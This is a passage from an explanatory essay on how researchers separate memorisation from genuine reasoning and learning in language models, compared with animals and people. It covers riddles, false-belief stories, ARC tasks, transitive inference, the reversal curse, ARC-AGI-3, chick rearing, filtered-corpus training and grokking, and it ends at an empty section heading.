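Fascendini and colleagues also tested whether each model had memorised the riddles by giving it the first 40% of each one and asking for the rest. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. When a model had memorised a riddle, its odds of solving it were 1.43 times as high as when it had not, but its odds of solving the altered version were only 0.76 times as high. A stored answer explains why memorisation helped with the original and hurt with the altered version, whereas low ability or a confusing question would lower scores on both.

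The 34-point gap probably overstates the difficulty for current models, because the experimenters never used the models' extended thinking modes. They asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation, while the people had no time limit. The question "How is this possible?" also encourages solvers to look for a trick, although people mostly avoided doing so. The weakness varies between models, since Gemini 3.1 Pro changed strategy on the large majority of altered riddles even without extended thinking.

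### Stories about false beliefs

Similar alterations have shaped the argument about whether models understand what other people believe. In a standard story, someone finds a bag that is labelled "chocolate" but contains popcorn. She cannot see inside, so she should expect chocolate. The psychologist Michal Kosinski had a research assistant who did not know his hypothesis write forty new stories of this general kind, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. Using new stories makes it less likely that a model succeeds by memorisation, but it could still succeed by learning a pattern in which the character always believes the label.

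In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman changed that pattern by making the bag transparent. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that GPT-3.5 solved the original story but often still predicted that the character would believe the label when she could see the popcorn. Ullman's test is similar in logic to the goggles test with apes, in which two barriers look alike but only one blocks the view.

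Many of the errors on Ullman's stories disappeared when researchers in 2025 spelled out physical implications, such as that a character can see what is inside a transparent bag. A model must otherwise infer this before it can work out what she believes. A model that merely repeated the label should have gained little from the hint, so some of the failures seem to have come from missing the meaning of "transparent" rather than from being unable to represent a belief. However, telling the model that the character sees popcorn also brings the text closer to stating the answer.

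*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) used altered stories again, this time to test newer models. In one, Adu puts a flower in a transparent bag of water, and Lin moves it to an aquarium while Adu is away. The paper concludes that reasoning makes models more robust to such changes. The gap that Ullman found in GPT-3.5 is therefore a poor guide to how reasoning models perform, though they may still be misled at times.

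Other researchers have replaced the stories with games in which a player gains by predicting an opponent. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had GPT-5 play an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk. Its opponent, an employer who chooses whether to inspect, was a program designed to anticipate the player's expectations. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did over 150 rounds. GPT-5 also outperformed people in a version of rock-paper-scissors with the moves renamed J, Q and Z, and it adjusted to opponents that reasoned to different depths.

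A model cannot win such a game by recalling who believes what in a familiar story. But it may learn the opponent's habits from the record of earlier rounds, and those habits help predict the moves of an opponent that follows a fixed algorithm. Success is therefore good evidence that GPT-5 can predict flexibly, but weaker evidence that it represents the opponent as having beliefs.

### Right answers by unintended rules

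The evidence so far has come from comparing scores before and after a problem is changed. Beger and colleagues instead asked solvers to produce the correct grid and describe the rule behind it in words. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simple ARC-style problems built around concepts such as "inside and outside".

With text input, OpenAI's o3 produced the correct grid about 76% of the time, slightly more often than people, who did so 73% of the time. But when its grid was correct, o3 stated the rule the designers had intended only 73% of the time, compared with 72% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 80% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 91% for people.

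One problem showed a row of colours and required the solver to return the middle one. Claude's rule was to list the digits that stood for the least common colours, sort them and take the second smallest. This gave the right grid, but only because of how the digits happened to be assigned, and a different assignment could make the rule fail. A person who saw the colours would have no reason to notice their numerical order.

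The human figure excludes the 19% of people's rules that the researchers could not classify, usually because the rule was unclear or missing. If none of those people had found the intended rule, the human figure would fall to 74%, about the same as o3's. People also saw pictures while the models read digits, and nobody has tested whether people given digits would take the same shortcuts. Solvers may not have used the rules they stated, although the models' grids matched their stated rules in over 90% of the cases that the researchers checked.

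When the models received pictures, grid accuracy understated their ability, rather than overstating it as it had with text. o3 got only 29% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40% of the problems, so it often recognized the rule but failed to produce the correct grid.

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, gave five newer models a stricter test. For each ARC task, a model had to produce the correct grid and also use the rule in five other ways: write a program for it, judge whether five examples followed it, make up a new example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. The three best models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, produced the correct grid for 84% to 89% of the tasks. The five models succeeded at all five other uses on 21% to 58% of the tasks, depending on the model.

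Some of that drop is expected because a model has to succeed five times on the same task. A model that succeeds at each use 90% of the time, with unrelated failures, will succeed at all five on only 59% of tasks. Beger and colleagues also did not measure how often people succeed at all five. More damaging, the models often contradicted their own rule even after writing a correct program for it. On 50 new tasks that the researchers made by hand, the models succeeded at all five uses only 1% to 8% of the time.

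The repeated runs help test the graded view. GPT-5.4 passed everything on 185 of 400 tasks in one run and 188 in another, with 146 tasks in common. That is more than the roughly 87 expected if it had the same chance of passing every task, but less than the near-complete overlap expected if it knew a fixed set of rules. GPT-5.4 therefore seems to have been reliable on some tasks, while its results on others varied between runs.

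A study from November 2026 supports the same conclusion. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program to generate 1,600 new tasks for the ConceptARC concepts. Eight models with downloadable weights averaged 54% on the original problems, which had been public since 2023, and 31% on the new ones. Contamination may explain some of this gap, but the new tasks may also be harder. For example, the new counting tasks required overlaying coloured stripes on the grid instead of producing a simple bar.

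Each new task had ten test grids, all following the same rule. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one of the ten in 93% of tasks and all ten in 23%. Someone who understood the rule but made a mistake on one grid in twenty would still solve all ten about 60% of the time, so careless mistakes would have to be quite common to explain the result by themselves. Rules that work for only some of the grids are a plausible part of the explanation. The models tested were smaller than the leading closed models, so these figures do not measure the best AI performance.

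### Problems with no known answer

An altered problem always resembles a familiar one. The most extreme test uses problems that nobody has solved, because the training text cannot contain their answers. Testers still need to check that these problems are unsolved. In October 2025, GPT-5 appeared to have solved several problems listed as open on a website about the mathematician Paul Erdős, but it had found published solutions that the site's owner did not know about.

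Two results from November 2026 are much harder to explain in that way, because specialists had worked on both problems for decades. One concerns the minimum spanning tree problem, in which the task is to connect a set of towns as cheaply as possible, given the cost of each possible cable between them. Since 1995, computer scientists had known a method whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of possible cables, but it relied on random choices. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published one that makes no random choices. In a passage that Scott Aaronson quotes on his blog, they write that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify those ideas.

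The other is the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns shapes with flat faces in many dimensions. It held that any two corners of such a shape are connected by a fairly short path along its edges, with a length limited by a polynomial in the number of faces. OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof, and Gil Kalai, a mathematician who has long worked on the problem, reported that it had passed Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

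Neither system can have retrieved a stored solution. A model also cannot reach a disproof by giving the answer that usually follows such a question, because every step of a proof has to hold. This rules out the simplest lean explanation of these successes, although that explanation fits many of the mistakes on riddles.

A subtler explanation remains possible, in which the system combines existing techniques and partial results without any general ability to reason. As with Kambhampati's thesis, researchers can test this explanation only if its defender says in advance which combinations would be too distant for the system to make.

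A system may also find a correct proof through search, by producing many attempts while a checker rejects the bad ones, much as Thorndike's cats eventually opened the latch after many failures. There are too many possible proofs for blind search to work, so the system must at least be good at choosing which attempts to make. The fewer attempts it needed, the better it is at choosing, but a finished proof does not record how many there were. The closest equivalent to first-trial performance would be the first complete argument a system writes, before any checker or person has responded to it. Researchers could collect these arguments for many open problems and compare the proportion that are correct with the proportion that are correct after checking, which would separate the system's own contribution from that of the checking.

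## Can a language model learn the answer during the test?

A language model's answer in a fresh context is the equivalent of a bird's first choice. The context is all the text the model receives as input. The prompt contains one problem, with no solved examples and no feedback on earlier answers. Researchers call this a zero-shot test.

A model's weights normally stay fixed during a test, so it can learn only from its context. Clearing the context removes whatever the model has learned there, and the experimenter can then run the first trial again. This makes it possible to collect a thousand first choices from one model, but only one from each crow. Those thousand answers show accurately how often the model gets that problem right, but they all come from one subject, so the experimenter still needs to test other problems and other models.

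If an experimenter asks fifty questions in one conversation, only the first is a first trial. Products that carry notes from one conversation to the next cause the same problem. Reasoning models can also try several answers in their working and reject some before giving a final one, so the final answer may not be their first attempt, even without feedback from the experimenter.

### How a model learns from its prompt

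In-context learning is a change in a model's answers caused by examples or feedback in its prompt. Suppose the prompt is "femp 7 glon 2 femp", in which femp and glon are invented words. A language model will usually continue with 7. One mechanism that produces this answer is the induction circuit. It consists of attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. If each word is one token, it works like this:

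1. A head in an early layer adds to each token a record of the token before it. The 7 now carries the information that it followed femp.
2. At the final femp, a head in a later layer compares femp with these records. The best match is at the 7.
3. That head copies the 7 forward, which makes it the most probable next token.

Training built the circuit, but the link between femp and 7 exists only in the model's temporary activity. *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning* reports that learning such links in context changed how six models represented the linked items, making moderately similar items more distinct.

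### Recognising a task or learning a new one

A model can use the examples in a prompt to recognise a task it learned in training or to learn a new one. In 2022 Sewon Min and colleagues gave models prompts with labelled examples, such as sentences marked positive or negative, and found that accuracy barely fell when they replaced the labels with random ones. A model cannot learn the rule from random labels, so the examples must have helped mainly by showing what kind of text to expect and which answers were possible.

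The next year, Jerry Wei and colleagues swapped the labels, marking positive sentences negative and negative ones positive. This made each test sentence a conflict item. Small models mostly kept to the labels' usual meanings, while the largest ones often followed the swap. The largest models were also better at learning labels with no relevant meaning, such as "foo" and "bar".

The large models had evidently learned something from the prompt, but they only had to give new names to categories they already had. Learning a new rule is harder, and whether a model can do it depends partly on its training. *What cognitive science can learn from AI* describes small models that at first treated every new problem as a mixture of problems from their training. They solved unfamiliar problems only when that training was diverse enough.

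### Transitive inference in GPT-4o

Psychologists call it transitive inference when someone concludes that A is bigger than C because A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C. They test it in animals by rewarding correct choices between neighbouring items in a hidden order, then offering pairs the animal has never seen together. Popular Science's *Humans and animals can both think logically* reports that most of the primates, birds and insects tested have passed.

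Sunayana Rane and colleagues adapted the task for OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Position*. In their first experiment, the prompt listed the six neighbouring pairs from an order of seven items, and the model had to choose the bigger of two items. The items were animals in their true order of size, animals in the reverse order, or strings of random characters. In the second experiment, the model chose between two neutral words on each trial, and the only feedback was whether its choice was correct.

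| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Animals in true order | 97% |
| Random strings | 92% |
| Animals in reverse order | 78% |
| Neutral words, trial by trial with feedback | 40% |

GPT-4o could have answered the first version from what it knew about animals. Random strings are a better test, because no knowledge of the items could help. The reversed animals are conflict items, and prior knowledge evidently interfered with the model's answers on them. Seven items make 21 pairs, six of which were in the prompt. If the 78% covers all 21 pairs and the model got those six right, it was right on about 69% of the pairs it had to infer.

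In every version of the first experiment, accuracy tended to rise with the distance between the items. This is the symbolic distance effect, which also occurs in people, pigeons and monkeys. They find it easier to compare B with F than B with D, even though working through the order one link at a time would take more steps for B and F.

In the trial-by-trial version, GPT-4o saw each of the six neighbouring pairs ten times. It learned the correct choices within three to five trials per pair and kept getting them right, but performed at chance on new pairs. The paper is inconsistent about which new pairs were tested. It says the test left out words near the ends of the order, yet it reports distances of up to six, and only the first and last words are six apart. If the test included that pair, the failure is more surprising, because in training the first word was always correct and the last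 never was.

### An associative learner would pass

A failure like this doesn't show that GPT-4o was merely learning by association. *Position* itself lists several associative models of transitive inference, and learners of this kind can pass the trial-by-trial task.

With five items, B is correct against C and wrong against A, while D is correct against E and wrong against C. B and D therefore have equal records, but a shared prediction error, like the one in the Rescorla–Wagner rule, gives them different values.

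In a simple model of this kind, each item has one value, V. When x is the correct choice over y, the learner expects a difference of V(x) − V(y), and the correct difference is 1:

error = 1 − (V(x) − V(y))

The value of x rises by a quarter of the error, and the value of y falls by the same amount. All values start at zero. Each round presents every neighbouring pair once, and the values change at the end of the round.

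| Rounds | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0 | −0.06 | −0.44 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0 | −0.14 | −0.59 |
| Many | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

After one round, A has a higher value than B, so B's next loss to A produces a smaller error. B's value therefore falls less when it loses to A than it rises when it beats C. The reverse happens to D, so B ends up with a higher value than D although the two were never paired. The model also produces a symbolic distance effect, because the values of B and D end up two points apart, while those of neighbours differ by only one.

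Real animals may do more than this. In 2019 Greg Jensen and colleagues reported that differences in reward could not explain how monkeys performed on the task. But a rule this simple is enough to pass, so GPT-4o's failure is not evidence that it learned in this way.

It more likely stored each pair separately. Geerts, Liu and colleagues found this strategy in a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models (*Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, 2025). They trained one network on a single fixed order of seven images, so it could store the order in its weights. It learned only neighbouring pairs but succeeded with distant ones, and it showed the symbolic distance effect.

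The researchers gave another network a new order in every prompt, so it had to learn the order from context. It answered correctly when the prompt contained the pair being tested. On other pairs, it was above chance only when the pair included the first or last item. The network had formed an induction circuit, which could only match a pair to one in the prompt and copy its label. Networks that were also trained on distant pairs did learn to make transitive inferences from context.

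Geerts and colleagues point out that the right answer for a distant pair is ambiguous if nothing shows that the items have an order, because a learner could reasonably treat each pair as a separate fact. The trial-by-trial test therefore measures whether a learner tends to assume an order, which it may not do even if it can follow the logic. Telling a model about the order should then help. They gave seven language models an added instruction to imagine the items on a number line or on a circle. The number line led to better answers in all but the smallest model, especially when the order contradicted common knowledge.

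GPT-4o dates from 2024, and its 40% result is weak evidence about reasoning models, which can write down a provisional order as they go. A rerun should include a version that mentions an order and a version that does not, since only the second tests whether the model assumes an order unprompted.

### Learning from context and learning by fine-tuning

Developers can also teach a model new facts by fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so the model keeps what it learned after the context is cleared. But it may be able to recall a fact in only one direction. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". The models could give the description when prompted with her name, but could not give her name when prompted with the description.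 The researchers called this the reversal curse.

Language models have this difficulty because training on "A is B" makes B more probable after A but does not directly make A more probable after B. Animals can have the same difficulty. In 1982 Murray Sidman and colleagues reported that monkeys and baboons trained to choose B after seeing A did not then choose A after seeing B.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested whether Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash could reverse invented facts. With all the facts in its prompt, the model reversed nearly every one. After fine-tuning on the same facts, it reversed almost none, although guessing among the four names offered would have been right 25% of the time. The fine-tuned model always preferred names that had appeared at the end of training sentences, and these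 were the wrong answers.

The advantage of context was smaller for comparisons between nonsense words, and almost vanished when the model had to draw conclusions about a category from a single fact. The fine-tuned model also reversed some facts that were part of a larger set of related facts. For example, if it has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, it can also use the second fact to infer that eagles are birds.

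Lampinen and colleagues used in-context learning to improve fine-tuning. They had a model draw inferences, including reversals, from the facts in its context, and added these inferences to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model then often did as well as one with the facts in its prompt, or better. *Enhancing LLM Knowledge Learning through Generalization* (2025) reports that paraphrasing the training sentences does not fix the reversal curse, while reversing them helps. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proposes another fix.

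People also have to store what they learn, so they are a useful comparison for both models that learn from context and fine-tuned models. Han and McClelland (2025), in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, taught people and three language models an invented ranking of five famous Americans by skill at chess. The learners saw only neighbouring pairs, always in the same order. Models learning from context passed 90% accuracy on these pairs within two repetitions, while people took about ten and fine-tuned models took 35.

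The fine-tuned models ended with perfect scores on the trained statements but were at chance on reversals. The 54 people who had learned the pairs well averaged 90% on the whole test when Einstein ranked above Elvis Presley and 86% when Presley ranked higher. The fine-tuned models averaged 79% and 73% in the same two cases. Models with all the pairs in their prompt did better than the fine-tuned models but worse than people, and they made more mistakes when Presley ranked above Einstein.

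Han and McClelland then gave one model the whole ranking as a single line, and it answered almost perfectly. Many of the people had made such a ranking for themselves, and they scored about ten points higher than the rest. The model could use a ranking but had not reliably built one from the pairs, even when the researchers asked it to reason first. That could also explain why GPT-4o did well when it was told in the prompt which items were bigger and badly when it had only feedback.

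### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

In most of these experiments, the experimenter chose what the model saw. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple computer games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, the model receives a grid of coloured cells and a few possible actions, and has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine what the model could learn from the earlier ones.

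*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) scores a model on how many actions it takes compared with a typical successful person. If the person finishes a level in *h* actions and the model takes *a* actions, the model scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to a cap. A model that takes ten times as many actions as the person scores 1%. In a five-level game, the first level counts for one-fifteenth of the total and the last for a third.

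The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. A model could finish the first level of every five-level game and still get that score if it took about 3.7 times as many actions as a person. The foundation says people can solve every game, which means at least two of ten testers finished each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

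OpenAI also found that its models could learn more than the standard set-up had shown. The set-up deleted the model's private reasoning after each action, and in long games it also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced old material with summaries, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Its weights had not changed, so much of what it learned during a game had evidently been in the deleted text.

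Later models did far better. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for September 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes results for November in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. In the standard set-up, these models could carry forward only the notes they selected. The adapted set-up also preserved their reasoning and condensed long histories.

| Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
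|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

Blind trial and error cannot explain these scores. The designers' standard was to accept a level only if random play would solve it no more than once in 10,000 attempts. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels. The model wrote down each game's rules in shorthand and used them to plan. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, called the result impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but said nobody knows how robust this ability is.

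Part of the skill may come from outside the model. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) made existing models write each game's rules as a program, check it against past moves and plan with it. Scores on the public games rose to about 99%, although the researchers reran the games with weaker results using another model and kept the better score. The models worked out the rules using a method that people had supplied. People seem less methodical when they play the games themselves, and *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) reports that they explore without a definite hypothesis more often than models do.

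A model may also have learned how to play such games before the test. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that, on the earlier ARC puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' standard number code for colours although the prompt had not mentioned it, which suggests that its training included many of them. Developers could likewise train a model on thousands of games that resemble ARC-AGI-3. The official scores come from private games designed to differ from the public ones, so such training would help less, but it could still teach a model which kinds of rule to expect.

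Researchers could measure how much a model learns during a game by clearing its context. The model would play all the levels in order in one run, and start at the last level with no record of the others in a second run. If it needs many more actions to finish the last level in the second run, it learned something useful from the earlier levels in the first. If it needs about the same number, it either brought that knowledge from training or can work out the last level from scratch. People could take the same test, but each person could start a given game only once.

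## Training models from scratch on designed data

Clearing a model's context shows how much it learned during a game, but not what it had encountered in training. An adult crow's past is just as hard to reconstruct. Controlled rearing avoids this problem because the experimenter chooses all of the subject's experience, either by raising an animal or by training a model from random weights, and then tests the subject on something that experience did not include.

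### Chicks that have seen one object

Newly hatched chicks suit this method because they can walk on their first day and manage without a parent. They also imprint, learning to stay close to a conspicuous object they see early in life. In 2013 the psychologist Justin Wood used imprinting to test whether chicks can recognise an object from a new angle when it is the only object they have ever seen.

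*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 35 chicks. Each chick hatched in darkness and spent its first week alone in a white chamber with a screen at either end. The only object it saw was an animated shape that turned back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, this shape appeared on one screen and an unfamiliar shape on the other, while cameras recorded which one the chick stayed near. The chicks recognised their own shape from the familiar range of angles and from 11 new ones.

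The unfamiliar shape always turned through the range of angles from which the chick had seen the familiar shape. Pixel by pixel, it therefore looked more like what the chick had seen before than the familiar shape did from a new angle. These were conflict items, because a chick that relied on this resemblance would have chosen the wrong screen. Wood and Wood (2015), in *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition*, found that resemblance in the earliest stages of visual processing could not explain correct choices of this kind either.

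These chicks had no other objects from which to learn how things look as they turn, so their ability must have come from a week with one shape, from what they already had at hatching, or from both. A grown bird with the same ability could have learned it from thousands of other objects.

Changing what chicks see after hatching helps to separate the effects of experience from those of the visual system they hatch with. Wood and Wood (2024), in *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, compared 11 chicks raised with a solid-looking shape and 12 raised and tested with line drawings. All 11 chicks in the first group recognised their shape. The line-drawing group was at chance overall after more than 100 hours with the drawings, although the chicks raised with one of the two drawings did somewhat better than chance. Object recognition therefore depends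 on the kind of visual experience, and hatching with a working visual system is not enough.

Even a chick raised in this way does not start from nothing, because the retina produces waves of activity without any light before birth or hatching. A network with random weights has had no such activity unless the experimenter supplies it. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) reports that networks trained on simulated waves developed the large-scale organisation of a newborn visual system.

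Pandey and colleagues trained networks in a virtual copy of Wood's chamber. A simulated chick moved around and recorded 10,000 images for each rearing condition, and the networks learned from these without labels. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on the networks' output to tell the two shapes apart, and tested it on angles it had not seen. Accuracy ranged from 69% to 83% across five learning methods, compared with 50% for guessing.

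Unlike the chicks, the networks had the help of a classifier that received labelled pictures of both shapes from 11 of the 12 ranges of angles, though it still beat chance when it received pictures from only one range. A 34-layer network with random weights scored 76%, so much of its score came from its built-in structure. The best evidence of learning comes from a 10-layer network, whose score rose from 60% before training to 89% afterward.

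### Removing a construction from the text

Deleting a grammatical construction from a language model's training corpus is the equivalent of raising a chick without other objects. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) explains the distinction linguists draw between direct evidence for a construction, which is a sentence that contains it, and indirect evidence, which is other text from which a learner could infer that the construction is acceptable.

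Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied phrases such as "a beautiful five days", which are odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. Their corpus had 100 million words, a realistic amount for a person to encounter while growing up, and included 2,448 such phrases, in about 0.02% of its utterances. They trained small models on the full corpus and on a version without these phrases.

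The test paired new phrases of the same type with four faulty versions each, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days". A model passed an item only if it scored the correct phrase above all four. Random scoring would pass 6.25% of items. Models trained on the full corpus passed 70%, and models trained without the construction passed 47%.

Other models were trained on text in which an ungrammatical order, as in "five beautiful a days", replaced the real construction. They passed only 37% of items testing that order. Models did better on a grammatical order that was absent from their training data than on an ungrammatical one that appeared in it more than 2,000 times, so something else in English must have helped them learn the grammatical one.

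To find out what models learned the unseen construction from, Misra and Mahowald also removed related phrases from the training data. Models trained without phrases that treat a plural amount as a single thing, such as "a few days" or "six months is a long time", gave the construction a lower score. Removing a large amount of random text had less effect. Removing phrases like "the beautiful five days", which look more like the construction, made almost no difference.

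One of the largest effects came from a much simpler regularity. Adjectives follow "a" or "an" nearly 15 times as often as numbers do, which makes "a beautiful five" more likely than "a five beautiful" whatever the rest of the phrase means. When the researchers evened out these frequencies, the models' scores for the construction fell. But the models could not have relied on this surface cue alone, because a program that used only the frequencies of sequences of up to four words passed no items.

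Such experiments depend on finding every example to delete. Misra and Mahowald tested the effect of missing 300 examples by rewriting that many of the real phrases in an ungrammatical order. The models trained on them scored almost the same on that order as models that had never seen it, so a few missed phrases are unlikely to explain the 47%.

### The evidence left behind

In 2024 Abhinav Patil and colleagues applied this method, which they called filtered-corpus training, to 15 grammatical phenomena. For each one, they removed the direct evidence from a corpus of Wikipedia text, trained models on the rest, and tested them on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. Accuracy usually fell only modestly. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) concludes that memorisation alone cannot explain the models' success.

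In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026), however, removing direct evidence had limited effects, which varied by phenomenon and type of network. Removing complex questions may even make learning easier, because the remaining sentences are simpler.

A filtered corpus still contains indirect evidence, and until recently researchers had to guess what it was. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, searched for it with influence functions, which estimate how much one training sentence contributed to a model's behaviour. The basic formula is:

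change in loss if the sentence is removed ≈ (1/N) qᵀH⁻¹g

- N is the number of training sentences.
- g is the gradient of the model's loss (its prediction error) on the training sentence, which shows how the loss changes with each weight.
- q is the gradient of the loss on the grammar test.
- H records how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change.

If a small change to the weights improves the model's performance on both the training sentence and the grammar test, the result is positive, and removing the sentence should make the model's test answers worse. H is too large to calculate exactly, so Dai and colleagues approximated it and adjusted the scores so that sentences with large gradients would not dominate.

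For each of Patil's phenomena, they set aside the direct evidence, took the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences (about 2.5% of the corpus), and retrained models without those sentences. For all 15 phenomena, this lowered accuracy more than removing matched random sentences did, by a median of 12 percentage points. Removing sentences that merely shared vocabulary with the test had less effect.

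Some of the influential sentences are easy to interpret. In one test pair, the subject is "patients" and the verb phrase is either "didn't investigate themselves" or "didn't investigate itself", with a clause between the noun and the verb. One influential sentence was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves." It has the same agreement between subject and pronoun but lacks the intervening clause. A learner could generalize from this sentence to the test pair by using a rule about subjects or a looser similarity between sentence patterns, and the experiment does not distinguish between them.

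High accuracy can also depend on a narrow set of training sentences. The models scored 82% on a test about the word "only", but removing the indirect evidence for it lowered their accuracy by 42 points more than removing random sentences did. Dai and colleagues did not check the influential sentences by hand, so their filters may have missed some direct evidence.

### Combining familiar words in new ways

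With an artificial language, the experimenter writes every sentence and can keep test items out of the training data. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands such as "walk twice" and "run left and look", each paired with a sequence of actions. When they chose the test commands at random, recurrent networks, which predate transformers, got almost all of them right.

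In the harder version, the training data included "jump" only on its own, alongside full commands with the other verbs. A person who knows "walk twice" and "jump" can work out "jump twice", but the best network got only about 1% of the new "jump" commands right. The random test, where scores were nearly perfect, had not revealed this failure.

Lake and Baroni largely overcame the problem in 2023 with meta-learning for compositionality. They trained a transformer on many short episodes. Each episode assigned different meanings to the words and gave a few examples. Because the meanings kept changing, the network could not store them in its weights and had to learn to combine the meanings shown in the examples. It got over 99% of the "jump" commands right but still failed when a command required a longer sequence of actions than any in training.

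The original failure also depended on how few verbs SCAN has, because memorising how each one behaves works well enough when there are only a handful. In 2022 Arkil Patel and colleagues showed that standard networks could handle a new verb almost perfectly once training included many more verbs. In 2025 Florian Redhardt, Yassir Akram and Simon Schug found that larger networks and more data could produce this kind of generalisation without special training, as long as the training tasks covered enough of the possible combinations. The early results therefore reflect one kind of training rather than a limit on neural networks.

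### Generalising long after memorising

The length of training can matter as much as its content. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues trained a small transformer on half of the possible division problems in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, in this case after 97 values. The network answered these problems almost perfectly within 1,000 training steps but needed nearly a million to do as well on the other half. The researchers called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

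The network received the numbers as arbitrary symbols, so a new problem did not resemble its correct answer more than it resembled any other answer. This makes simple stimulus generalisation an unlikely explanation. A test after 10,000 steps would have found only memorisation, even though the same network could learn the rule.

In 2024, Boshi Wang and colleagues tested whether transformers could learn to reason from stored facts. In the composition task, the network had to join two facts. For example, if Ann's mother is Beth and Beth was born in Rome, then Ann's mother was born in Rome. In the comparison task, it had to use two people's ages, stored as separate facts, to say who was older. The training data included all the single facts but only some of the conclusions.

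| Type of reasoning | New combinations of facts that had appeared in other training conclusions | Facts that had never appeared in any training conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | Succeeded after long training | Failed |
| Comparison | Succeeded after long training | Succeeded after long training |

The last column is the stricter transfer test. The network had learned to compare any ages it knew, but it could compose only facts that it had practised composing. Wang and colleagues also found that progress depended mainly on the ratio of conclusions to single facts in the training data, rather than on the total amount of data.

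Developers of large models usually do not repeat their text hundreds of times, as small experiments on delayed generalisation have done. In 2025 Ziyue Li, Chenrui Fan and Tianyi Zhou reported similar delays in a language model with seven billion weights that went through its text only once. The model moved from memorising to generalising at different times for different groups of training data.

### How many tasks are enough?

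Designed data can also show when a model learns from its prompt instead of relying on its weights. In 2022 Stephanie Chan and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of labeled handwritten characters. The transformers learned new labels from the prompt if training had included many rare characters and the same character tended to appear several times close together. When trained on a few common characters, they stored the labels in their weights. Ordinary text contains some common words and many rare ones that tend to appear in clusters, and transformers trained on a similar mixture could both learn new labels from the prompt and recall labels stored in their weights.

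Allan Raventós and colleagues measured the switch in 2023 using linear regression. Each task had a hidden list of weights, w, and each example paired an input x with an output y = w·x plus some noise. From the examples in the prompt, the transformer had to predict y for a new x. It could do this in two ways:

- A memoriser compares the examples with every task it met in training and averages those tasks' weights. A task whose squared errors on the examples add up to E counts in proportion to e^(−E/2σ²), where σ² is the variance of the noise.
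- A general learner finds the w that best fits the examples, with a mild preference for small weights, whether or not it has met that w before.

Suppose x is a single number and the training tasks had slopes of 1 and 3. The prompt gives the examples (1, 5) and (2, 10), which imply a slope of 5. For x = 3, the memoriser will answer 9, using the closest slope from training, while the general learner will answer close to 15.

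In the main experiment, the transformers switched from memorising to generalising at roughly 16,000 training tasks. Generalising required varied training tasks as well as practice, as it did for the pigeons trained with more pictures.

Longer training does not always favour the general solution. In 2023 Aaditya Singh and colleagues found that a network's ability to learn from its prompt could appear and then fade as the network stored more answers in its weights. Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) explained such changes as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. A general rule is simpler, so a network tends to find it first, but the network can eventually predict the training tasks better by memorising them. Whether a researcher finds memorisation or generalisation therefore depends on the variety of the training data and on when in training they test the model.

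### Planets without gravity

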